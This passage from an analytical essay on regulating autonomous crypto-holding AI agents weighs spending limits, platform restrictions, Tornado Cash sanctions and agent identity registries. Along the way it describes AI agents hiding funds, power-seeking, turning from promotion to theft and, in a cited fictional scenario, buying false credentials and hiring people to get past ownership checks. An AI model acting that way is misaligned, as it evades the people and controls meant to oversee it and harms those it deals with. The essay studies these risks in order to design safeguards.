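People can also limit what an agent does without stopping it. *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* (2026) finds that nearly all mature systems for handling agents' funds enforce some kind of policy on what an agent may sign. A limit of $100 a day would have kept Lobstar Wilde from accidentally giving away its whole treasury, and an agent that wanted to hide $5,000 would need 50 days to do it. Such a limit works whatever the agent's motive, so it is one of the few measures here aimed at power-seeking as well as promotion. But the safer ways of enforcing these limits often depend on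 the company that runs the signing service, so the agent's backers have to trust that company.

### Whether restrictions make things worse

Hyperdimensional's *On the Loose* argues against banning agents that pay their own costs. It predicts that agents without access to lawful work would turn to crime, much as the War on Drugs made the drug trade more harmful. Qu and colleagues argue that strict platforms also give deployers a motive to make their agents independent of any platform, because account suspensions and sudden policy changes threaten the agents' income. They conclude that central control would affect how common such agents are, but not whether they exist.

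Displacement happens elsewhere online. *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (2026) examined forums around the time the US Congress passed a bill against such images in April 2025. One site had about 103 more posts a week in its "AI-generated" category than the study estimated it would have had otherwise. Posts tagged "Fakes" on the same site didn't change significantly, so the increase wasn't uniform, but the bill clearly didn't make the material disappear.

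The case of Tornado Cash, a set of programs that hide the trail of crypto payments, suggests the opposite. Nobody could alter its code or take it down, but the US government sanctioned it in August 2022. Within a month, its use had fallen by more than 90% on all three blockchains examined in *The Impact of Sanctions on decentralised Privacy Tools* (2025). It never recovered, even after the government partly lifted the sanctions in March 2025. Some users may have switched to other tools, which a count of Tornado Cash transactions can't show. Breaking sanctions also carries far heavier penalties than breaking a social network's terms of service.

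A memecoin seems more like Tornado Cash than like a deepfake forum. Tornado Cash hid payments well only when many people used it, and a memecoin has value only while many people are watching and willing to buy. A forum user can still get what they want on an obscure site, but a deployer who moves an agent to one loses most of the buyers. Restrictions that make agents that depend on hype rare and obscure would therefore achieve most of their purpose. This argument doesn't cover an agent that switches from advertising to theft, because theft doesn't require followers.

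To address that problem, *On the Loose* proposes giving every agent a permanent identifier that links it to a responsible person or marks it as having none. Lawful agents could keep working, while criminal ones would lose access to ordinary commerce and have their assets frozen. In Hu and Fangting's fictional future, a rule that every agent must have a human owner eventually fails because an agent buys false credentials, hires people to pass the identity checks and invents an owner for itself. Although that example is fiction, people already run many accounts under false names, so an identity system would have to deal with false identities long before any agent tried to use one.

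Restrictions could also cost some projects useful money, such as the trading fees Steve Yegge received from GAS. Slower sales and honest disclosure would still let people raise money this way, though probably less of it. Grants avoid the problem because a fixed sum doesn't grow when an agent causes a scandal. But Truth Terminal was lucky to get its grant from Marc Andreessen, and most small projects can't count on similar luck.
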